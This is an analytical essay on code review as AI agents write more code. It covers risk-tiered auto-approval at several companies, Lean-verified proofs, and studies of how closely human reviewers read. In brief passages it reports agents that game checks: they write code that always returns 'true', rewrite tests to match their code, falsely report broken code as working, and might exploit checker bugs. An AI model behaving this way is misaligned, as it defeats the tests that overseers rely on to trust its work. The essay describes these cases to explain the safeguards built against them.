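Czerwonka and Greiler asked whether a company gains anything by reviewing every change in the same way. They recommended applying review more precisely rather than abolishing it, which in 2015 mostly meant choosing better reviewers and writing better guidelines. Several companies have since concluded that some changes need no human reviewer.

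### Letting routine changes through

Risk-tiered approval sorts changes before anyone reads them. Routine changes go through on automated checks, and people read the ones that could do serious damage. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe how this works at Vercel, a web hosting company. Its largest shared codebase receives over 400 changes a week. Until recently each one needed a person's approval, and the average wait was 29 hours. People approved more than half of the changes without comment, and 18 percent of them in under five minutes.

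An AI model now labels each change as high or low risk after examining the changed lines, the title and the description. Changes to payments, security and login code count as high risk and still need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation and tests count as low risk, and an AI agent approves them. The average wait has fallen to 10.9 hours.

During the trial, engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that somebody had reviewed. Both groups were low-risk, which makes this a better comparison than most companies offer. But engineers could choose to have a change reviewed, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and two reverts are too few to show which route is safer. Reverts also count only the faults that someone has noticed, so Maya's change would have counted as a success until the next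 long outage.

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where a "diff" is a code change), is larger and has more stages. It first checks who or what wrote the change. A recurring task for an AI agent, such as removing unused code, qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted them. Some code is excluded, including code that falls under financial-reporting law. A model then scores the risk that the change will cause an incident, and each kind of change has its own limit. Changes from trusted automated tasks qualify if they are in the safest half, but people's own changes must by default be among the safest 5 percent. Finally, an AI reviewer has to be at least 80 percent confident that every edit is of a safe kind. A change that fails any stage goes to a person, and even approved automated changes wait for a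 while so that someone can still reject them.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. Because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, these would probably have caused fewer incidents than the rest no matter who approved them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, so the comparison can't show what human reviewers would have added. It does suggest that the system is good at picking safe changes.

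Meta has better evidence about the riskiest changes, where the policy is to add human attention. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomized trial on 15,794 of these changes. For half of them, the tool assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another expert. Reviewers left 6 percent more comments, authors abandoned 13 percent more changes, and almost 10 percent more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold in their final version. Changes took less than half a percent longer to go from submission to merging. The researchers call these promising signs of better review, but the risk score comes from the same model that selected the changes, and they did not report whether fewer defects reached users.

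Other companies describe similar systems. Intercom approves more than 19 percent of the changes in its two main codebases without a human reviewer, though any engineer can ask for one, and whoever ships the change remains responsible for it. At Customer.io, which makes marketing software, AI-approved changes take a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before AI approval. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* adds that the riskiest changes now take about a day.

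Open-source projects seem to have moved the other way. In a sample of GitHub projects, more than half of the AI-authored changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for changes by people. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, interpret this as growing caution after projects were initially willing to merge agents' work unchecked. They also warn that such trends can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer.

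### Judging the risk before reading the change

Risk-tiered approval requires someone, or some system, to judge how dangerous a change is before anyone has read it properly. The main objection, which *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also raises, is that a dangerous change may look routine and so miss the careful review it needs. Even experienced engineers can misjudge the risk. When Intercom tested its automated reviewer on old changes, the tool flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, then discovered that the new text contradicted a rule in another part of the code.

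Adams and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Meta's risk model flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that would cause incidents. Suppose 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The model would flag 1,000 changes, including 30 of the 50, and miss the other 20. About one in 33 flagged changes would cause an incident, compared with one in 450 unflagged changes, but the unflagged changes would still account for two-fifths of the incidents. RADAR's other checks should stop some of these. Meta (2025) describes its understanding of risk as imperfect and statistical, but still useful in many decisions about which code to release.

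Companies try to err on the side of caution. Vercel's designers reasoned that a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review, while a missed danger sends unread code to customers. Their model labels 93 percent of changes that affect data integrity and 92 percent of security changes as high risk. To limit the damage from the dangerous changes it misses, they send a person every change of 100 files or more and any change to certain protected files. According to Benjamin Stark, one team at the software company Ona owns the risk criteria, and the head of product design and engineering must approve any alteration to them, including a switch to a different AI model. People there still need to understand which kinds of change are dangerous, even if they no longer read each one.

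A risk model would need information about the two-hour limit to detect the actual danger in Maya's change. It could also use a cruder signal and send the change to a person because it affects payments. Under Vercel's rules, the change would have gone to a reviewer, who would have been Daniel. Similarly, in Vercel's trial, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had labeled high risk and a person had then reviewed and approved.

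The argument for partial understanding also conflicts with its own account of what review is for. If review exists partly to teach people and spread knowledge of the code, a team loses some of that each time a change goes through unread, even if the change is safe. DX's newsletter makes this complaint about automated approval in general, saying that each skipped review saves a little time, but together they may remove one of the main ways a team comes to understand its own system. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off currently favors automation at Meta, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect that this could change as it takes on more. Vercel leaves the choice to its engineers, who still review 43 percent of low-risk changes and leave no comments in 70 percent of those reviews.

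## The view that machines should do the close reading

Under risk-tiered approval, people still read the dangerous changes. A more radical view is that people should stop reading most code closely. They should decide what the software has to do and how to check that it does it, and leave AI systems to write and read the code. On this view, Daniel should have spent his twelve minutes asking what should be true of every payment after an outage, which he never did, instead of studying Maya's loop, which a machine could have checked.

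### Why people would stop reading code

The argument starts from the amount of code. In *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026), Ankit Jain cites data from more than 10,000 developers. In that data, teams that use AI heavily merge 98 percent more changes, and their review time rises by 91 percent, though he doesn't specify whether that means time spent reviewing or time spent waiting for review. Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to engineering teams.

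Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's main shared codebase took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at twelve minutes each would take 6,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 750 people.

Jain would therefore have people review specifications, plans and acceptance criteria before the code exists, and ask whether the agent is solving the right problem. The programmer Simon Willison makes the milder claim that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, passes on David Poll's point that review is mainly for deciding whether a change should be part of the product at all. A person can often decide that without reading the code.

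Jain says the agents often deviate from instructions and will confidently report that broken code works. He would have an agent write a script that passes or fails, rather than ask it whether it succeeded, and he would combine several imperfect checks.

### The retry change, step by step

A person first states the intent, which is that the shop should stop losing orders during long outages. Someone also has to decide whether this is worth doing, since some customers would prefer a prompt cancellation to a five-hour wait.

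Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, wants the specification, a written statement of what the software must do, to be detailed enough to make correctness checkable. For example, "Make six attempts, start with a ten-minute wait and double it each time, and cancel only if all six fail" would be detailed enough, but "Keep trying for longer" would not. Some rules apply to every change in an area. Jain's example for payments is that all amounts must use the same data type for money.

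The team then writes acceptance tests that the result must pass. Jain recommends writing them as ordinary sentences that describe the expected behavior and that a tool can run. Maya might write that if the bank doesn't respond for three hours and then recovers, the order goes through. Jain insists on writing the tests before the code. Maya updated hers along with the code, and an agent that controls both can make almost anything pass.

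An agent now writes the code. Jain suggests having three agents each write a version, then keeping the one that passes the most checks or changes the fewest lines. He would also limit an agent to the files its task requires. That could backfire in the shop, because the agent might never see the two-hour limit, which is in a file the task doesn't seem to involve.

Other agents review the result. In Jain's scheme, the coding agent isn't told what the reviewing agents will check, and the reviewing agents can't edit the code to make their own job easier. On the Claude Code team, several agents look for bugs at once, others vote on whether each finding is real, and an unresolved finding blocks the change.

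Finally, if the change needs human approval, a person decides whether to give it. The Claude Code team sorts changes by risk, as Vercel does, and requires zero, one or two human approvals accordingly. In a later talk, Jain (2026) advises reviewing the evidence against the intent. Maya's approver would look at the specification, the test results and the AI reviewers' findings, and open the code only if something seemed wrong.

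### Teams that no longer read every line

In August 2025 an OpenAI team started a new internal product with an empty codebase and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Five months later the codebase had about a million lines, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 changes. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. People may review changes but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome.

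Testing the product soon took more time than the engineers had, so they enabled the agents to start the program, operate it and read its logs. They also set strict rules about which parts of the code may depend on which, and automated checks enforce them. The agents still copied bad patterns they found in the code. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up, then gave most of that work to agents. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a system will hold up over years.

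StrongDM, a security software company, had a stricter rule that people must not review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) recalls that agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares this to hiring an outside testing team. An AI model estimates how often the results would satisfy the user.

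StrongDM's agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these, including failures that would be dangerous to stage on the real services. An imitation payment company might well have exposed Maya's mistake, but only if somebody had thought to have it take the money, withhold its replies for two hours and count the charges. The method can also be expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, and Willison says the approach interests him far less if it really costs $20,000 a month.

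Neither company published defect rates, but Anthropic's Claude Code team did report how often engineers had to revert changes. Claude writes about 90 percent of the team's code, and machines do most of the reading. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If the number had doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, engineers would still have reverted a fifth more changes than before. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the review process from that of better models. Osmani, who had warned about comprehension debt, co-wrote the article, which concedes that review has a second purpose, building shared understanding of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the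 codebase.

The people giving these accounts know the work well, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents. Agarwal and colleagues caution that public writing about AI and code review over-represents vocal early adopters. OpenAI's team had no old code to work around, but Cate (2026) notes in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that most teams aren't building from scratch. She compares them to self-driving cars sharing the road with human drivers. Bronsdon (2026) no longer reads code and tells others to stop, but even he makes an exception in *My Robot Army* for truly critical systems.

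### A proof of 17 million lines

The best example for this view comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a formal proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the fundamental rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

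Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language called Lean. At the pace of Fagan's inspections, 150 lines an hour, a team would need about 57 years of full-time meetings to inspect it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

The communities used four tests that a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), had set out the week before. They first confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the work behind it before there was a proof. Dozens of people then confirmed that the code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the statement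 in Mathlib. Finally, several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one checker that took less than 28 minutes.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, explains that two files state the results and prove them by citing theorems from the other 175,185. A person who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read those two files and the definitions they use.

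People also need reasons to trust the checker. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that people had found very few serious bugs in it for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. He created a new checker that comes with a proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. The communities used it on Alpöge's code.

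This is close to the division of labor Jain wants for software. People understood the statement and had good reasons to trust the checkers, so they could accept the proof without reading it. They still did not know why the hypothesis is true, and the communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. A company might be content with code that works for reasons nobody there knows, at least until someone has to change it.

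### Checking the statement

Even in mathematics, a person can misread what a machine has checked. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes 0³ + 0³ = 0³ a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but an attempt to prove it would fail.

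A valid proof of the wrong statement is harder to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper might assume so.

Some statements are also long. The company Axiom released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because experts had already agreed on a short statement of it.

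### What the specification leaves out

The specification for Maya's change covers six attempts and the waits between them. Even if a machine proved that an agent's code met this specification in every possible case, some customers would still pay twice, because the specification doesn't require the code to charge each customer only once. Ordinary software seldom has a complete specification, so a machine can confirm that code meets every written requirement when the code breaks an unwritten one.

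One reader replied to Jain that people who believe in this way of working are naive about how hard it is to write a full specification. Osmani had made a similar objection. In a passage Willison quotes, the programmer Armin Ronacher says a project's shared understanding is rarely written down in one place. Some of it is in documents and code, and some is in conversations, arguments and the experience of explaining a change to someone else.

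Jain's standing rules are a partial answer. If the shop had written down that no order may be charged twice, machines could check every later change, including Maya's, against that rule, and the team would not have to rely on Daniel remembering it. An AI reviewer could also guess the rule, since almost no shop wants to charge a customer twice for the same order, and might find the two-hour limit by reading the other file.

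But a rule is useful only if someone tests it in the right cases. In each attempt, the request may get lost, the payment may go through but the reply may get lost, or the reply may arrive and end the process. With up to six attempts, there are 127 possible sequences, and in 64 of them no reply arrives. Maya's test doesn't distinguish between these 64, because it doesn't count charges, and it doesn't cover the other 63. A machine could run all 127 in moments, but first someone, or some AI system, has to realize that a payment can succeed without a reply.

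Some ordinary software has a formal specification. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers write a model of the system, prove security properties of the model, and run tests to compare it with the code that customers use. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the real code also depends on those tests. This approach makes sense for a security component with clear rules, but a shop is less likely to use it for its checkout, where the rules also depend on customers, banks and another company's software.

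For the retry change, a person still has to understand that no reply from the bank does not mean the payment failed. They also have to decide whether five hours is an acceptable wait and whether any simulated payment company treats repeated reference numbers as the real one does. Daniel could do all this without reading Maya's loop, but he would need to know how the payment system behaves, and programmers have often learned that by reading each other's code.

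## How much reviewers understand when they approve

Daniel approved Maya's change while understanding only part of it, and the three views make different assumptions about how often that happens. People who see understanding as the bottleneck suspect that reviewers often approve changes they barely understand. People who accept partial understanding assume that reviewers know what they are leaving to the tests and to their colleagues. The case for having machines read the code instead is easier to make if people were not reading it closely anyway.

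### Ten experienced reviewers at work

To watch skilled reviewers at work, Gonçalves and colleagues recruited ten people whom others recommended as great reviewers or who had reviewed code for at least ten years. Most led or mentored a team. In video calls of about an hour, the reviewers took short and long changes from their own queues and thought aloud as they worked. The interviewer mostly kept quiet, then asked why they had worked in that order. The calls produced 25 reviews, including 15 of open-source code, and nearly 15 hours of recordings.

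The researchers extended Letovsky's model to explain what they saw. Reviewers form a mental picture of the actual change, but they often also have one of the change they expect to see, and sometimes one of an ideal solution. They judge the code by comparing it with these. One senior developer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it." This comparison is quick, and it can be accurate if the reviewer knows the system well. Daniel presumably expected a loop with more attempts and longer waits, and he found one. He had no expectations about the reference number, so the comparison could not reveal the problem.

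Reviewers often form their expectations by talking to the author beforehand. Several said that agreeing on a solution first makes the review more efficient. One team leader explained that he then has less need to challenge the author and mainly checks whether the code matches what they agreed. His quick approval may therefore follow a long conversation that the review tool never recorded. He may also approve a mistake that was part of the agreed solution.

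In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context, usually from the title and description. Reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. With larger changes, some reviewed the easy files first, while others started at the core of the change and followed the data from there. Others divided the change into chunks, such as one step of the author's work at a time, or only the parts that responded to their earlier comments. Working in chunks can leave a reviewer without an overview, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading everything in order. In four reviews, the reviewer also ran the code.

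### Full, focused, partial and shallow reviews

The reviewers also limited how much they tried to understand, and Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish four scopes. In a full review, the reviewer understood the whole change. In a focused review, they considered only certain aspects, such as whether the reason for the change made sense, or only the parts they knew most about. In a partial review, they read some sections and left others unread, sometimes because they stopped early. In a shallow review, they understood the change only superficially and based their judgment on something else, such as the tests or the other reviewers' expertise.

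These scopes describe how well a reviewer understood the change itself. Daniel followed every line of Maya's edit, so his review might have counted as full, even though the problem was in a file she had not changed.

Some reviewers limited their reading when a change was large. One reviewer read only part of a change because it was impossible to keep all of it in mind. Another said that when a change is really big he trusts the automated tests, and if they all pass he assumes the change does not affect existing behavior.

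Limited reading isn't necessarily careless. A review can take several rounds, and one reviewer didn't need a question answered that day but did need the answer before approving. Another would rely on a second reviewer to go deeper into code he didn't understand. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that what the author and reviewers understand together can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands everything. Their argument is close to the case for partial understanding, which works if somebody understands the rest.

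In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) treat understanding as something a reviewer needs in order to decide, not as the goal of the review. They studied ten people at a multinational software company who thought aloud during 34 reviews. They compare reviewers to the fire commanders in Gary Klein's research, who recognize a situation as typical and take the first action that seems likely to work. By this analogy, a reviewer reads until a decision seems good enough.

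The company's review tool offers votes from -2 to +2, and a change needs a total of +2 before anyone can merge it. A vote of +1 means the reviewer approves but wants someone else to look too. Under the rules Gullstrand Heander and colleagues describe, two +1 votes are enough, so a change could be merged while each reviewer was counting on someone else to read it more closely.

### Which changes the experts approved

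Five of the 25 reviews that Gonçalves and colleagues watched ended in approval, 11 in requests for changes, and nine in comments without a verdict. Four of the five approved changes were small, with one, four, 13 and 41 added lines, each in a single file.

The fifth added 376 lines across eight files. The reviewer had already been through it at least once and felt free to skip files that had no comments. He was the only participant who said being watched might have made him more thorough than usual.

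Thirteen of the 25 changes added more than 100 lines, and this was the only one of them that anyone approved. The reviewer who said he trusts the tests when a change is really big approved one change during the study, and it replaced a single line. He left comments on the other change he reviewed, which added 158 lines, rather than approving it.

The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people sometimes read shallowly, and it explains why they do. But it offers little evidence on whether they approve large changes after a shallow reading. Gonçalves and colleagues did not report how many reviews fell into each scope, and they did not follow the other 20 changes to a final decision. They also chose exceptional reviewers, who knew that someone was watching, so a tired colleague working alone may well read less and approve more.

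### Approvals without comments

Studies of larger numbers of reviews have to rely on what the tools record, and comments are the simplest thing to count. Most changes at Google get no comments beyond the approval, and the same was true of more than half at Vercel. *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*, a post by Graphite, which sells code review software, covers changes that active programmers merged from January 2023 onward. Reviewers left no comments on 46 percent of them and fewer than three words on another 19 percent, usually some version of "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

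Graphite counted the words in reviews, though the title of its post mentions minimal review. A reviewer may write nothing because the change is trivial, they settled everything with the author beforehand, or they read the code carefully and found no fault. The count also misses shallow reviews that contain comments.

Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, set out to list and count poor review habits. They drew seven habits from 39 academic and practitioners' sources, then asked 32 experienced programmers about them. One was the "looks good to me" review, in which the reviewer reads carelessly and approves at once. All 32 programmers accepted this definition, and 15 rated how often they encountered such reviews at 3 or higher on a five-point scale.

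The 32 respondents were personal and professional contacts of the researchers, and most worked for well-known companies. Doğan and Tüzün thought these companies' rules made bad habits rarer than elsewhere. But respondents could not see what their colleagues had understood, so they may have mistaken some quick approvals for careless ones.

Doğan and Tüzün then examined 226,292 merged changes in eight open-source projects and found at least one bad habit in 72.2 percent of them. That figure excludes "looks good to me" reviews, so it doesn't measure rubber-stamping. They left those reviews out because the programmers doubted that they could be detected accurately. One explained that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it immediately, which would count as a bad habit under the definition but isn't one.

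The 72.2 percent instead covers other faults. About 35 percent of the changes were not reviewed by anyone but the author, about 33 percent lacked an explanation or a link to the problem they addressed, and about 24 percent took more than two days. The figure also includes very large changes and reviews that went back and forth more than three times. Slow reviews and long exchanges may even mean that somebody was reading closely.

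*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) compares changes with and without reviewer comments, because the researchers could not detect superficial reviews automatically. Of the changes they studied, which came from five large projects, 64.7 percent had no comments. After examining reviews by hand, they judged superficial ones to be 3.5 times as common among the changes without comments. Developers were also more likely to alter these changes after approval. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often a team had to reopen the problem the change was meant to solve.

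A lack of comments is therefore a warning sign, but we can't work out how common superficial review is from a ratio alone. If 2 percent of the reviews with comments were superficial, 7 percent of those without would be, and the overall share would be about 5 percent. If the figures were 20 and 70 percent, the overall share would be about 52 percent. The people judging the reviews also had less evidence of care when nobody had commented, which could account for part of the difference.

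Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, classified 14 of 100 randomly chosen OpenStack reviews as shallow. They looked for signs such as comments about names and spacing, or no comments on particular lines of a complex change. Three people judged each review and largely agreed. But an expert who understood a complex change and found nothing wrong with it could leave the same signs. The sample also covered reviews in general, so 14 percent is not the share of approvals that were shallow.

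*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) uses a more refined proxy for thoroughness, the proportion of changed files that receive comments. The study covered 23,241 changes on GitHub and compared reviewers who commented on files in the order the tool lists them with reviewers who jumped around. Those who jumped around commented on a larger share of the files and approved slightly less often. They may have read more carefully, or their changes may have had more problems, which would also produce more comments and fewer approvals. In larger reviews, even they stayed closer to the tool's order. The study excluded every approval without comments, because it needed at least two comments to determine an order.

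Companies' own figures need the same care. The share of Anthropic's code changes that receive substantive comments doesn't directly measure how well reviewers understand the code. A rise in approvals of agents' changes could come from better code or from less careful reading.

### Lines per hour

Reading speed seems more relevant to understanding, since nobody can understand 1,000 lines of unfamiliar code in a minute. Researchers have continued to study it since Fagan set a pace of 150 lines an hour. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) cites work by Kemerer and Paulk (2009) on how reading speed affects software quality.

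Herrington, in *The Math Doesn't Work*, describes a dashboard on which changes of under 200 lines averaged 15 minutes in review and changes of over 1,000 lines averaged 20. Reading 1,000 lines in 20 minutes would mean reading 3,000 lines an hour, 20 times Fagan's pace. The times suggest that reviewers rubber-stamped large changes, as Herrington concludes, but the dashboard tracked how long changes sat in review, not how long reviewers spent reading them. The account also comes from one programmer's personal blog.

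Even an accurate reading speed can mislead. One of the reviewers Gonçalves and colleagues watched had to review a change of 34,520 lines, most of them in a generated file. If he had spent a whole hour on it, he would have gone 230 times as fast as Fagan recommended, but he might still have read everything that needed reading. He also spent time running the code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

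Another reviewer went through a change quickly, without stopping to think. She said that she checks every change to the project and knows its code very well, and that something completely new could take her an hour. Daniel spent twelve minutes on 20 lines, a rate of 100 lines an hour. This is slower than Fagan's pace, but he still missed the double charge.

### Active reading time at Meta

When engineers at Meta set out to shorten the wait for code reviews, they worried that reviewers would respond by rubber-stamping changes. They therefore tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, which they expected to fall if rubber-stamping increased. Chat reminders about overdue reviews shortened the wait without significantly changing Eyeball Time.

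Meta uses Eyeball Time in experiments, so it can compare reviewers who have a new feature with reviewers who don't. But less time doesn't necessarily mean less understanding. Meta rebuilt the tool that suggests reviewers partly to pick people who know the files, and they need less time to understand a change equally well. Smaller changes and better descriptions would also reduce Eyeball Time, and confusing code would increase it.

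Total reading time also doesn't show how the reading was divided among reviewers. One reviewer who reads for twelve minutes and three who each glance at the change for four minutes produce the same total, although the three may have understood much less. A steady total shows only that reading time has not fallen. If reviewers were already skimming before an experiment, a feature that left them skimming would still pass this check.

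Meta's code review tool has a feature, inspired by streaming services, that offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one. Engineers who use it perform 44 percent more review actions than the average reviewer. They may have been keener reviewers to begin with, or they may spend less time on each change. Eyeball Time, which measures active reading time, would help distinguish these explanations, but Meta's post gives no figures for it.

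### Asking the reviewers

Some reviewers admit that they approve changes they don't understand. Ebert and colleagues received 54 valid responses to a survey about confusion in code review. Of the respondents who said how often they felt confused as reviewers, 20 (about 41 percent) said it happened in at least half of their reviews, and only five said it never did. Respondents mentioned 98 effects of confusion on reviews, including delay 31 times and "blind approval" eight times. One person wrote, "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and added that this is how serious bugs reach customers.

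These are counts of what people mentioned, so they don't show that 8 percent of confused reviewers approve blindly. Others reacted the opposite way, and one was much more likely to reject a confusing change. The sample is also unusual. The researchers got 17 valid responses from the 4,645 emails they sent in the first round and found the other respondents through Facebook and Twitter. People who are often confused may have been more willing to take part, but people who approve blindly may have been reluctant to admit it.

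A better method would be to question reviewers about the code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment that comes close to this. Some participants reviewed changes that mixed several purposes, and others reviewed changes separated by purpose. The researchers then asked them questions, including one about the rationale for the change. Participants who had the separated changes rated them as better structured. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups gave similar answers about how easy the code was to navigate and understand. But those answers were the participants' own opinions, and an experiment like this can't show how well people understand the changes they approve at work.

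No study seems to have questioned reviewers about real changes they had just approved, although one may exist. Gonçalves and colleagues interviewed their reviewers about what they had done and why, but did not test what they had understood. Tests of reviewers are rare. Davila and Nunes surveyed 139 papers on code review published up to 2019 and found that researchers had mostly evaluated new tools and techniques without involving people.

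Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could sample the previous day's approvals, hide the code, and ask each reviewer what the change did, why the team needed it and what else it could affect, much as Fix and colleagues did. The questions would have to come as a surprise, because reviewers who expected them would read more carefully.

### How common superficial approval is

Superficial approval happens: some reviewers admit to it, and nearly half of Doğan and Tüzün's respondents encountered it fairly often. Nobody has measured what share of approvals are superficial. The 46 to 65 percent of changes that get no comments isn't even an upper limit, because reviewers can comment on changes they don't understand. Based on what programmers report, it is reasonable to guess that superficial approval is common, but there is no good evidence that most approvals are superficial.

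The evidence is weakest for large changes, which matter most if AI agents are going to write more of the code. It consists mainly of Herrington's dashboard and one reviewer's remark about trusting the tests. Gonçalves and colleagues watched experts review 13 changes that added more than 100 lines, but the experts approved only one of them.

Each of the three views therefore lacks some evidence. People who see understanding as the bottleneck have shown that it is hard to achieve, but not how often reviewers approve without it. Those who accept partial understanding can point to experts who limit their reading for good reasons, but can't assume that ordinary reviewers choose what to skip as carefully. And those who would hand the reading to machines can't claim that little would be lost, because nobody knows how much human reviewers understand now.

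## Whether better understanding leads to better approvals

Researchers can test whether better understanding improves approvals even without knowing how well reviewers usually understand code. They plant defects in code, make the code easier or harder to follow, and count how many defects people find or how many bad changes they accept. Company logs can't supply these counts because nobody knows how many defects the logged changes contained.

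A reviewer who misses a planted defect may have misunderstood the code, skipped the part that contains the defect, or read it without knowing that such a flaw exists. Daniel seems not to have looked, since he never opened the file with the two-hour limit. Even if he had opened it, he could still have approved Maya's change because he misjudged when the fifth attempt would run or did not know that a payment can go through while its reply gets lost. These failures need different remedies: a clearer explanation for a reviewer who misunderstood the code, a tool that brings up the second file for one who did not look, and a reminder about double charges for one who did not know the danger.

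### Complex code and wrong suggestions

For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 people to review a set of changes and to accept or reject a proposed revision, which is a piece of code rewritten in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub and similar tools let people accept a revision with a single click. The researchers suspected that when code is hard to follow, reviewers think less about a revision and just accept it.

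The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI system. Each participant saw only one combination. The researchers also took into account whether the revision was correct, because accepting an incorrect one, which they call over-compliance, lets a mistake into the code.

People who reviewed the complex code accepted incorrect revisions more often. The difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large. There was no good statistical evidence that the label had an effect of its own or made complexity more or less harmful.

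The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. If participants were split evenly between the two labels and about half of each group accepted the revision, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The margin would be wider for incorrect revisions alone, because fewer people would have seen them.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments with labels that say who wrote the code, which gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues gave 37 students code changes labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted the machine's changes slightly less often. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code. When the students knew that a language model had written it,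 they put more effort into some of the checks and did better on some measures. A label may therefore change how people read code without changing what they accept.

The result on complexity indirectly supports the view that understanding limits review. Singh and colleagues varied the code and recorded decisions, so we can only infer that people accepted bad revisions because they understood less. The participants might instead have given up sooner. At the software company Vector Informatik, developers who reviewed samples of varying complexity found fewer faults in the more complex ones. They also took longer over those samples and rated the work as more demanding, so they do not seem to have given up early.

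A decision about one revision is also narrower than the one Daniel faced. Somebody had already picked out the code that needed attention and written an answer for the participant to judge, whereas Daniel had to work out for himself where a problem might be.

### The same flaw in a small change and a large one

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professionals, each review one small change and two large ones. The researchers had added defects to the changes, which came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. Participants had no time limit, and half spent more than 84 minutes in total.

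Reviewers found an average of 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones. They found about 16 defects per hour in the small change and about 9 in the large ones. Some of the gap could be due to harder defects in the large changes, so the researchers compared a single type of flaw, in which the programmer passes two values to a piece of code in the wrong order. The small change contained one such mistake, and 38 of the 50 reviewers found it. One of the large changes contained two. Among the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, nine found one of the mistakes and eight found the other.

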